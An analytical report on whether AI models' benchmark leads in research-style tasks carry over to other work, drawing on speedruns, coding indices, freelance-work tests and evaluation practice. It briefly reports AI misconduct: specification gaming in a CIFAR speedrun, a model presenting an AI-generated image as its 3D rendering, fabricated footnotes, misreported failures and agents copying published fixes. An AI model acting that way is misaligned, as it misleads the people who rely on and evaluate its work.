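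Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the general index, compared with 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scores 170 in maths, a record at the time, but 164 in software, three points behind Fable 5.1. For models near a benchmark's difficulty, a three-point gap corresponds to about 6 percentage points on a benchmark as gradual as WeirdML and 16 on one as steep as ARC-AGI. The six-point gap between Astra's maths and software scores is equivalent to about five months of progress at the frontier.

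These scores are less precise than the general index because they use fewer results. To score a model in a domain, Epoch AI requires results between 5% and 95% on only two benchmarks. It also takes some scores from developers and outside leaderboards, so differences between scaffolds may account for part of a software gap.

The strengths and weaknesses of Anthropic's models were fairly stable for a long time. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude were better at software and worse at maths than their general scores implied. The weakness in maths was shrinking by May 2026, when Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had maths scores within one point of their general scores.

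Then Claude Fable 5 took the lead in maths. It scored 88% on a revised version of FrontierMath's hardest tier, against about 75% for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on that tier in early 2026. All the models ran in Epoch AI's standard scaffold at maximum reasoning effort, so the scaffold is unlikely to explain the change.

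Claude was weak at maths for its general level through several generations, then caught up. That is hard to explain if one ability determines performance on every task. Anthropic may have invested more in maths, though nobody outside the company knows what it trained on. OpenAI has since regained the lead, reporting 98% for Astra on the same tier.

OpenAI's weakness in software is harder to confirm. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, biology and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but they call it "bad at software engineering", which matches Epoch's finding for its predecessor. But OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as the state of the art in software engineering. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested coding agents and found that GPT-6 Astra matched Fable 5.1 in Claude Code at about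 40% lower cost. The test compared whole systems, so a good scaffold may have made up for a weaker model.

Labs can also hold an ability back. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic deliberately left cybersecurity tasks out of Claude Opus 5's training. That would be pointless if training on other tasks improved cybersecurity just as much.

### Training on maths or code alone

Experiments can measure transfer directly by training a model in one domain and testing it in others. Most use *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model attempts each training task several times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The main alternative is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions.

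Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models with strong maths scores and found that most had not improved much in other domains. Models from RL transferred their gains better than models from fine-tuning. To isolate the cause, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same maths problems with each method:

| Training | Maths | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning tasks |
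|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

Each figure is the average of scores on four benchmarks. The paper gives 60.0% for the RL model on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0%.

Training on maths alone also raised the RL model's scores on other reasoning tests, but about two thirds of that improvement came from a single planning test, where its score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. The starting score may have been so low because the base model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, often failed to give an answer in a usable form. Without the planning test, the average gain was about 9.5 points, compared with 26 in maths.

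The results of Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, support this reading. They ran RL in one domain at a time on two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a base model and one that already followed instructions. MATH500 is a set of maths problems and Zebra is a set of logic puzzles:

| Training | Base: MATH500 | Base: Zebra | Instruct: MATH500 | Instruct: Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
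| None | 56.4% | 0.3% | 69.0% | 31.5% |
| Maths problems | 76.0% | 21.5% | 72.6% | 29.7% |
| Number game | 67.2% | 21.1% | 72.4% | 29.4% |
| Code | 50.8% | 31.2% | 72.0% | 32.1% |

Every kind of training raised the base model's Zebra score from almost nothing to between 21% and 31%, but none changed the instruct model's score much. The base model probably learned to present an answer, which the instruct model could already do. But the instruct model's score on another set of puzzles rose from 10.1% to 25.0% after training on maths problems and to 17.6% after training on code, so some of the transfer may be real.

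Training a model in one area can also lower its scores in others. Training on the number game lowered the base model's average on two coding tests from 67.5% to 29.6%, but the instruct model's only from 72.9% to 70.5%. After code training, the base model did worse on most maths tests. Li and colleagues attribute this to rigid output habits that made its answers hard to extract.

Other studies of maths and code found different patterns of transfer. In *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025), training on either one improved the other. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained small models to pick the best of several solutions. Training on maths made the models better at choosing code, but training on code gave limited gains in maths. The researchers suggest that unit tests are a noisier training signal, because a faulty program can pass them.

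*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that RL on ordinary chat prompts, with another model scoring the answers, improved performance on maths and code almost as much as RL on maths problems did. The training was therefore probably drawing out mathematical skill the model already had. But training with automatically checked answers soon stopped helping on open-ended tasks. The experiments covered only single answers from small models. If the same holds for agents, a lab can't expect a model to become good at open-ended research just by training it on problems with checkable answers.

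### Training agents

Frontier models have already had a lot of RL, so the more relevant experiments start from capable models and train them on long tasks with tools. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta et al., 2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 office tasks that involved documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research, but no software engineering. The model first learned to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6. It was then trained with RL, with a reward equal to the share of requirements it met.

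The last column divides the gain on each benchmark by the gain on unseen office tasks, both in log-odds:

| Benchmark | Before | After | Gain in log-odds | Share of the office gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen office tasks | 10.0% | 27.5% | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Toolathlon (varied work with tools) | 22.2% | 31.8% | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (bug fixing) | 20.5% | 26.3% | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| BFCL-V4 (calling functions) | 55.7% | 59.2% | 0.14 | 0.12 |

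Luck in the choice of tasks does not explain the gain on SWE-Bench Pro. The trained model solved 77 tasks that the original had failed and, judging from the two scores, failed about 35 that the original had solved. The gain on office tasks is less certain because that test has only 40 tasks. The trained model solved 12 that the original had failed and failed about five that the original had solved. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in seven. The shares in the table are therefore rough.

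A way of working seems to have transferred. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of attempts in which the model ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3% after training, and the model added about a quarter as many lines of code as before. In a Toolathlon task that required calculating how often clicks led to store visits, the trained model used the correct formula. The original model divided the numbers the wrong way round and carried on even after noting that some rates exceeded 100%.

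This is evidence for a partly deep world, since checking one's work is useful nearly everywhere. But the experiment covered one model and one training run, and the researchers did not compare office training with an equal amount of software training. Some of the improvement may come from imitating Kimi rather than practicing office work. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports the same gains on the tool-use tests and shows that they were uneven even within function calling. Scores rose by about five points on agentic and multi-turn questions but fell slightly on two other kinds.

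Training closer to the target has larger effects. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, gave Kimi K2.7 Code one pass through 1,700 coding tasks. The reward was the share of hidden checks passed, so an attempt that met 3 of 12 requirements earned 0.25. An attempt that broke any existing feature of the software earned nothing. The model improved on all six coding benchmarks in the study:

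| Benchmark | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% | 4.7 points |
| DeepSWE | 31.0% | 43.4% | 12.4 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 14.6 points |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 10.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 7.6 points |
| SWE-Marathon | 5.0% | 25.0% | 20.0 points |

The model's gains extended to two scaffolds not used in training, so it had learned more than the habits of one scaffold. It improved least on SWE-Bench Pro, whose format is closest to that of the training tasks. It gained 20 points on SWE-Marathon, where the tasks are to build whole systems, including machine-learning projects, which takes hours. But SWE-Marathon has only 20 tasks, and the model went from solving one to solving five.

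A fairly small change in behaviour can produce gaps this wide. Before training, the median failed attempt on DeepSWE already passed 86% of the checks for the new feature, so the model often needed to fix only a few problems to succeed. The study tested only coding, so it cannot show how narrow the improvement was. The researchers work for Surge AI, which produced the training tasks in both this study and the office one and has an interest in showing that its tasks are useful.

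Two other studies did measure a wider range of tasks. *Rufus-Air* (2026) trained a model on tool-use tasks filtered from a collection of 10,000, set in about 1,000 artificial environments. Its scores on two other tool-use benchmarks rose by 7.8 and 9.8 points, while its scores in maths, science, coding and instruction-following stayed level or rose modestly. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) trained agents in generated environments, then grouped new environments by how much they differed from the training ones. Average gains were 0.56 in new environments of familiar types and 0.63 in somewhat different ones. They fell to 0.24 and 0.16 in two groups that required different kinds of decisions or limited how far an agent could explore.

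In these experiments, transfer from one domain to another was usually positive but partial, which fits neither pure explanation. If agent A's whole lead of 0.82 came from training on research-style tasks, and 12% to 40% of it carried over, as in the office experiment, A would lead by 0.10 to 0.33 on other agentic work. On a task of medium difficulty, A would then score 2 to 8 points higher than B, instead of 20. A's lead in paper reproduction might not last long, since B's developer could train for the same work. Training on 1,700 tasks was enough to raise Kimi's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by 14.6 points.

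## What happened when research-task gaps were compared with other results?

Outsiders rarely know what a lab trained its model on, so they cannot predict how far a lead will carry over. But they can compare pairs of models that evaluators have tested both on research work and on something else, and published results include several such recent pairs.

### Epoch AI's own work

In February 2026, a researcher at Epoch AI tried to hand over three real jobs to AI agents: rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model, writing a newsletter article, and moving a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. None of the results was good enough to use (Epoch AI, *How close is AI to taking my job?*, 2026).

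Two companies' products attempted the last job. Claude, working through a browser extension, got stuck on copying the text. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, copied the main text but made up the footnotes. Based on the "Claudiness" component, on which Claude models stood out for operating computers, one would have expected Claude to do better. Its lead on benchmarks did not help with this job, although a couple of attempts are weak evidence and the two products connect to the browser in different ways.

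Epoch then turned the idea into a regular test. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six models tasks from five categories of Epoch's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The score is the share of requirements met, and the requirements are those Epoch would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first in October with 65%.

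That tie matched broader measures, with the two models two points apart on the ECI and level on Artificial Analysis's general index. But models with the same total can have different weaknesses. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart. In general, the models did better on coding and data analysis than on work that required judgement.

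The choice of tasks also affects the comparison. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If Astra could not, the comparison leaves out a real difference between the two.

The tie was gone a month later, when *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a score of 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models have roughly equal ECI scores. Astra scored the same as its predecessor did in October, so if the tasks and grading did not change, the whole gap comes from Fable's improvement.

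Neither model met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the six models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the key findings. Fable met more of the requirements than Astra, but this doesn't show that Fable can do research and Astra can't.

Epoch's staff graded the work by hand. This is slow, so the test has few tasks, and its average can depend on one or two of them. If the November average covers five equally weighted categories, as the October one seems to, a 17-point lead could mean 17 points in every category, or 85 points in one and none in the others. If the lead varied between categories with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval for the average lead would run from about −8 to 42 points.

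### The same two models on GDPx

On GDPx, the benchmark by Kan and colleagues from the previous section, the same two models placed in the opposite order, with GPT-6.2 Astra scoring 19.3% and Fable 5.2 scoring 16.4%. The 206 tasks come from 14 specialist companies and cover 11 fields, including alignment, software engineering and "recursive self-improvement" (AI research aimed at building better AI).

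A 2.9-point gap on 206 tasks could easily be luck, since its standard error is up to 3.8 points. But Fable's lead at Epoch did not fully carry over to GDPx. That lead, 82% to 65%, is 0.90 in log-odds, slightly more than agent A's lead over agent B. If all of it had carried over, Fable would have scored about 37% on GDPx instead of 16.4%, and a 20-point shortfall is too large to be due to chance.

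Kan and colleagues say that safety classifiers, which block requests that look dangerous, lowered both models' overall scores on GDPx. They published a second ranking that leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, the three fields where the classifiers block requests, and gives partial credit in law and finance. An OpenAI model still came first. In biology, Google's Gemini 4 Neon did best, probably because its rivals refused more often.

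Scores in the separate fields could in principle show whether models that lead in AI research also lead in software, but the 206 tasks are split across 11 fields, or only about 19 per field on average. If two models each score around 20% in a field, the standard error of the gap between them is about 13 points, so one would need to lead by about 25 points before we could rule out luck.

General ability therefore doesn't explain Fable's lead at Epoch. Fable may lead because Epoch's graders value clear, well-presented work and OpenAI's recent models are worse at producing it. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that on long office projects, GPT-6 Astra produced better analysis than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but presented it less well. Kan and colleagues call OpenAI's newest models "extremely unpleasant to work with" and blame very heavy reinforcement learning. However, Fable produced the cluttered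 chart in October, which is evidence against this explanation. The scaffolds or the small number of tasks could also explain the lead, and the published results are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Reproducing published papers

CORE-Bench is the real benchmark most similar to agents A and B's task. An agent receives the code and data from a published paper and has to reproduce the paper's results. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard runs the benchmark.

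According to TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, the CORE-Bench leaderboard team declared the benchmark solved after a researcher submitted a new entry that used Claude Code as the scaffold, with the same model as before. This account attributes the improvement to the scaffold, but TinyFish does not give the scores before and after the change, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Anyone who had compared the earlier entry with another lab's agent would have blamed the model for some of the scaffold's weakness.

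Switching to Claude Code does not always help. In the earlier scaffold experiments, replacing a scaffold that lacked something important produced large gains, but swapping one good scaffold for another changed little.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

The largest recent gaps on research-style work come from the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 attempts by 18 models, each on a machine with eight GPUs.

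An agent starts with a training script that needs 3,290 steps to bring a small model's prediction error down to a fixed target. It edits the script and runs experiments to try to reach the target in fewer steps. Most successful changes are to the optimizer, the part of the script that adjusts the network after each step. The human record is 2,600 steps, so an agent that gets down to 2,945 has achieved half that improvement. To claim a result, an agent must run its new script eight times from fixed random starting points. The average error must beat the target by a margin that would occur by chance only about once in a thousand tries. The agents had no internet access.

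These are the results for some of the models. The two percentages are the share of the distance to the human record:

| Model | Scaffold | After 24 hours | Best result | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 41% | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 36% | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | Prime Agent | 24% | 52% | 3.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi Code | 22% | 46% | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 16% | 39% | 3.0 |
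| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 19% | 36% | 6.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | Pi | 13% | 20% | 1.8 |
| Grok 4.6 | Grok CLI | – | 10% | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 8% | 8% | 1.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | Claude Code | – | None | – |

Fable 5 finished 46 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it led by only 22 points after 24 hours. For most models, Prime Intellect started at least three attempts, compared them after about a day and continued the most promising one. The runs then lasted very different lengths of time. Fable took three times as long to reach its best result as Opus 5, which trailed it by only 5 points after the first day.

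Luck matters a lot in such long runs. Two runs of the same model in the same scaffold were typically about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, which is 8 points on the scale above. Fable's first-day lead over Sol is almost three times that, so it's probably real. Its first-day lead over Opus 5 could be chance.

Most of the agents ran in their native scaffolds, so the results compare models combined with scaffolds. The exception is Kimi K3, which ran once in Kimi Code, its developer's scaffold, and once in Prime Agent, made by Prime Intellect. It scored 6 points lower in Kimi Code, a smaller difference than is usual between two runs in the same scaffold. If scaffolds matter as little for the other models, they cannot explain Fable's lead over Sol. However, one model in two scaffolds is weak evidence that they matter so little, and Prime Intellect has an interest in how its scaffold performs.

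The transcripts give better evidence about the cause. Almost all the models had similar ideas, and none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. The models differed in how they handled experiments. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run, or treated a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was wrong. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of its own bugs. The stronger models repeated experiments that had borderline results, went back to ideas they had rejected, and removed changes that no longer helped.

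Part of this skill was measuring the random variation between training runs, which the instructions slightly overestimated. The agent measured it in 62 of about 100 agent runs, and most of those 62 were near the top of the table. Careful experiments are useful in most research, so a lead that comes from this habit should extend to other experimental work. The habit would help much less with writing an article.

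METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and judged it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", based mainly on its result on a cheaper version of the speedrun and on information from Anthropic. METR did not extend the claim to tasks without a clear measure of success, which seems right given the results from GDPx and Epoch.

Speedrun results depend heavily on the setup. In a related test by the company Intology, which Prime Intellect cites, agents had 2.7 days on one machine and recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. Fable's 82% comes from a test with different models, a different version of the contest and a much longer run, so the two percentages are not comparable.

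### Fable 5 against two earlier models

Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 appear together in several other tests. Two of these give comparable numbers:

| Test | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT speedrun (distance to the human record) | 82% | 39% | 8% |
| KernelBench-Mega (speed-up of GPU code) | 18.7 times | 14.4 times | 4.3 times |
| Remote Labor Index (freelance projects accepted) | 15.8% | 8.3% | 6.3% |

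KernelBench-Mega is the most similar to the speedrun. An agent has to write a kernel, a program that runs directly on a GPU, and the score is how much faster the kernel runs than an optimised baseline. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives the results above and a speed-up of 11.1 times for GLM-5.2. All four models rank in the same order as in the speedrun. Two unrelated rankings of four models would agree completely only one time in 24. The gaps differ in size, though. Opus 4.8 got less than half as far as Fable in the speedrun, but its kernel was more than three quarters as fast as Fable's.

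The results were similar in a third speed contest, on CIFAR, a standard collection of small images. According to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable introduced new ideas, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly shortened the training schedule. Fable improved on the best existing solution. The other two could not improve on it and started from an older one, so the final gap between Fable and the other models also includes the difference between those two starting solutions.

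Fable was also the best at specification gaming, satisfying the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. Such gaming could produce a lead in a speed contest. In the nanoGPT speedrun, however, a separate language model checked every run hourly, producing hundreds of reports, and found no cheating.

The Remote Labor Index is a much harder test of whether the lead carries over, because it has little to do with AI research. Its freelance projects include 3D design, architecture, animation and audio work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the share of projects where human judges rated the agent's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The scores correspond to 38, 20 and 15 projects out of 240.

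Fable's lead over Opus 4.8 is 2.5 times its standard error, so it is probably real. Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 is less than one standard error. Opus made almost five times as much progress as GPT-5.5 in the speedrun, but its lead nearly disappeared on freelance work.

The three models ran in their native scaffolds with an added tool for using a desktop. A second agent criticised each piece of work, and the first revised it. The Center for AI Safety set a budget of $150 per project for Fable and $50 for the others, because Fable costs more per token and it wanted most projects to finish within the limit. The larger budget probably makes the comparison fairer, but a buyer with $50 to spend on each project might see a smaller lead for Fable.

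The same study shows how a grader can keep two models in the same order but change the gap between them. The researchers built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched people's decisions on older models. It then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while human judges had scored them at 6.3% and 8.3%. The automated judge's ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, but it cut Opus's lead from 2.0 percentage points to 0.9. One reason for the inflated scores is that grading the work accurately requires opening the files in professional software. For example, GPT-5.5 presented an AI-generated picture as a rendering of its 3D model, but only someone who inspected the 3D model would notice that it wasn't.

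Fable 5 also beat GPT-5.5 on FrontierMath, by about 13 points. It therefore led in speed contests, freelance work and maths, but its lead was very large only in the speed contests. General ability probably explains why Fable led in all three, and skill at running long optimisation experiments probably explains the rest of its lead in the speedrun.

### Closer rivals

Fable 5 was newer than the two models it beat. Models released at about the same time are a stricter test.

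Claude Opus 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 18 points in the speedrun. It also led by 8 points on SAEScientist-Bench, the interpretability benchmark from an earlier section, and by 5 points on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, which combines three coding benchmarks. It led by 4 points on the general index that the SAEScientist researchers used. This is the best example here of a research lead between two labs' current models that also appeared on other benchmarks. Even on the other research benchmark, the lead was less than half as large, though points on different scales are only roughly comparable.

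GPT-5.6 Sol led Grok 4.6 by 26 points in the speedrun, but Grok was ahead on SAEScientist-Bench, the same general index, and a test of business workflows (67% to 60%). The difference is probably due to the length of their speedrun attempts, since Grok's lasted 0.6 days and Sol's lasted 6.1. The older Grok 4.5 ran for 2.7 days and got more than twice as far as Grok 4.6. Prime Intellect treated such failures as the model's own if other runs in the same environment were healthy. That is reasonable for a buyer who needs an agent to work unattended for a week, but it means Grok 4.6's score reflects how long it kept working more than its research skill.

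Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 scored almost the same on the bug-fixing tasks in the repaired SWE-Bench Pro experiment, and which one scored higher depended on the scaffold. In the speedrun, Kimi K3 covered about half the distance to the record, while GLM-5.3 never produced a valid result. The bug-fixing tasks could have hidden a difference between the models, because both solved more than 95% of them. The scaffold could also have caused the speedrun gap, since GLM-5.3 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's native scaffold, while its predecessor GLM-5.2 ran in Pi and covered 20% of the distance. The speedrun result is therefore not enough to conclude that GLM-5.3 is bad at research.

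### One large gap inside a coding index

An index made of several benchmarks lets us check whether one large gap is typical of the others. Artificial Analysis ran GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex on the three parts of its Coding Agent Index:

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 56% | 37% | 19 points | 0.77 |
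| SWE-Atlas-QnA (questions about code) | 62% | 54% | 8 points | 0.33 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 68% | 72% | −4 points | −0.19 |

Although these are coding tests rather than open-ended research, the Terminal-Bench gap is about the size of agent A's lead over agent B. Someone who had seen only that result would have expected a lead of the same size on the other two tests, but the average lead there was 2 points. The loss on DeepSWE may be due to chance, because ruling out chance for a 4-point gap would take about 1,000 tasks, attempted once each.

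The Terminal-Bench gap stayed at 19 points when the scaffold changed. In the common harness that Artificial Analysis uses for its general index, Astra scored 59% and Sol 40%, each 3 points higher than before. This is good evidence that the lead comes from the model and not from Codex. It also shows that a lead can come from the model without extending to closely related work.

Astra's results outside coding were just as uneven. It was about 90 Elo points ahead of Sol on a test of long office projects and about 45 behind on GDPval, which covers shorter office tasks. On the usual Elo scale, Astra's work would win about 63% of head-to-head comparisons on the first test and 44% on the second. Astra may have stopped too early on GDPval, where it took only 24 turns per task at maximum effort, compared with 45 for Sol. Astra led Sol by 6 points on the general index and by 4 on the ECI. Both summary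 scores correctly indicate the winner on most of these tests, but not the margin.

### Two models from one lab

Comparing two models from the same lab removes some of the differences between companies. Training data and methods still change between versions, but the scaffold can be the same, and the lab's practices probably change less.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people used AI to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

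METR assigned the models at random, so stronger researchers were not systematically more likely to get the newer one. If people had chosen their own model, the best engineers might have picked Fable, and the gap between Fable and Opus users would have included the engineers' own skill. In METR's study, the difference between the groups should come from the model, apart from luck in who ended up in which group.

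The figure of 1.8 measures time, so it doesn't mean Fable's users ended up with a script 1.8 times as fast. It also doesn't measure the gap between the two models working alone, because a person can correct a weak model's mistakes, which narrows the gap, or give a strong model better directions, which might widen it.

The same two models differ much more on the Remote Labor Index, where Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects and Opus 4.6 completed 4.2%. Fable 5 also did better in METR's pilot. However, the two gaps measure different things, and on the Remote Labor Index the models used different scaffolds, with more time and better software for Fable 5, so the comparison cannot show whether Fable 5's advantage is larger on freelance work.

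A lab's newer or more expensive model can still lose to its other models on some tasks. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares Anthropic's published scores for Fable 5.2 and the cheaper Opus 5.5. Fable led by a wide margin on some benchmarks, including the Remote Labor Index, and by very little on others. On GDPx, Fable scored 16.4% and Opus scored 12%. Opus stayed ahead on GDPval and on the test of long office projects, where a judge assesses the finished work. Mowshowitz also prefers Opus for editing.

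### How often each part carried over

The table below attributes a lead to the model if the model is a more likely cause than the scaffold, the setup or chance. CORE-Bench is not in the table because the change there was between scaffolds, not models.

| Leader and rival | First gap | Same order elsewhere? | Similar size? | From the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | Epoch's work, 17 points | No | No | Unclear |
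| Fable 5, GPT-5.5 | Speedrun, 74 points | Yes | No | Probably |
| Fable 5, Opus 4.8 | Speedrun, 42 points | Yes | On one test of two | Probably |
| Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Speedrun, 18 points | Yes | No | Probably |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 | Speedrun, 26 points | No | No | Unclear |
| Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 | Speedrun, about 50 points | No | No | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol | Terminal-Bench, 19 points | Mostly | No | Yes |
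| Fable 5, Opus 4.6 | METR's task, 1.8 times as fast | Yes | Not comparable | Probably |

The order of the agents held in four of the eight cases and mostly held in a fifth. Those five are also the only cases in which the lead probably came from the model. The size of the gap was not clearly preserved in any of the eight.

These cases are pairs for which someone published both results, so they are not a random sample, and striking gaps get published more often than dull ones. The cases also overlap, since five of the eight use the speedrun and three involve Fable 5. In those three, the other model was older, and Fable 5 would be expected to beat it at most things. Of the four pairs of roughly contemporary models from different labs, only Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked in the same order on both results.

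## How can a particular gap be tested?

If agent A beats agent B by 20 points on one paper reproduction, a few dozen more runs can reveal a good deal about the cause. The cheapest checks should come first, because a rerun or a repaired fault may remove the gap and make a larger experiment unnecessary.

### State the claim

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which presents a January 2026 draft from the US standards agency, begins with defining the objective of an evaluation and only then turns to running it. For a gap between two agents, the objective determines which runs to pay for:

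| Claim | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| A's product does this job better than B's | Each model in its native scaffold, with the buyer's budget |
| A's model does this job better | Both models in several shared scaffolds |
| A's model is better at this kind of work | Both models on other papers |
| A's model is better at research | Both models on research tasks of different kinds |

The claim should include a size, because almost any result is compatible with "agent A is stronger". A test could disprove a more specific claim, such as "agent A will keep at least half of its 0.82 lead in log-odds on other papers".

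### Repeat the runs

Both agents should repeat the task at least three times with nothing changed. The new average should exclude the original run, because its unusually large gap is the reason for the test.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), the Shandong University study mentioned in the first section, shows how a gap can change between runs. Liu and Han ran seven models in three scaffolds on coding tasks and repeated many of the runs. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 tasks, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, one scaffold scored 3.4 points below another, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

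Repeated runs also show whether A's best attempts are better or A is only more consistent. *Beyond Final Scores*, the study of AI research-and-development tasks from earlier sections, gave seven models three attempts at each of 36 tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the strongest model led the weakest by 0.237 on average scores but by only 0.122 on the best of three attempts. On the GPU programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, but GPT-5.5 had the best single attempts. A buyer who can afford several attempts and can reliably pick the best one might reasonably prefer GPT-5.5 for that work.

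### Match the budgets

Agents given the same time limits can spend very different amounts of money. In that study, Opus 4.7 cost about $90 per task and GPT-5.5 about $17. An evaluator comparing what the models can do should set limits high enough that neither agent often reaches them. Matching the spending makes more sense when the aim is to compare what a buyer gets.

METR has a way to look for a budget effect without running the agents again. For each possible token budget, METR counted every run that had not finished by that point as a failure, and plotted the resulting scores. Doing this for A and B would show whether A's lead depends on the token budget, although an agent given a smaller budget might have worked differently.

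The evaluator also needs a rule for scoring unfinished runs. In Arjmandi's experiment on private coding tasks, the time limit stopped 81 runs, 22 of which already contained a correct solution. The original plan would have counted all 81 as failures, but the grader in the end accepted the 22. Either rule is defensible if the evaluator chooses it before seeing the scores.

### Read the transcripts

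METR (2024) describes a procedure for separating spurious failures, such as those caused by a broken tool, from real ones. The evaluator repairs the spurious failures and reruns the tasks until no spurious failures remain, then moves on to a separate set of test tasks. An outside reviewer can check the sorting against the transcripts. If a spurious failure occurs on the test tasks, METR allows the evaluator either to repair and rerun the task or to count it as a success. Counting it as a success may suit an upper estimate of one model's ability, but in a comparison it would favour the agent that hit more faults.

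The evaluator should read both agents' transcripts equally closely. If the evaluator repairs only B's failures, B's score can only rise, and the gap will shrink even if A suffered just as many faults. The evaluator should also read the successful runs. When Liu and Han's agents had web access, 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off the network.

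### Swap the scaffolds

Suppose these checks have halved A's lead. Over several papers, A now scores 70 in its own scaffold and B scores 60 in its own. The next step is to run each model in the other's scaffold as well:

| | A's scaffold | B's scaffold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 62 | 66 |
| Model B | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| A's lead | 20 | 2 | 11 |

The native gap is 70 − 60 = 10 points. The gap is 20 points in A's scaffold and 2 in B's, for an average of 11.

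The definitions in *MedicalHarness* split these scores into model effects, scaffold effects and interactions. A model's effect is its average score minus the overall average, here 60.5, which gives +5.5 for model A and −5.5 for model B. Model A's scaffold averages 60 and model B's averages 61, so the scaffold effects are −0.5 and +0.5. The interaction is what remains of a score after subtracting the overall average and both effects. For model A in its own scaffold, the overall average and effects add up to 60.5 + 5.5 − 0.5 = 65.5, but the score is 70, so the interaction is +4.5. It is also +4.5 for model B in its own scaffold, and −4.5 for both swapped pairs.

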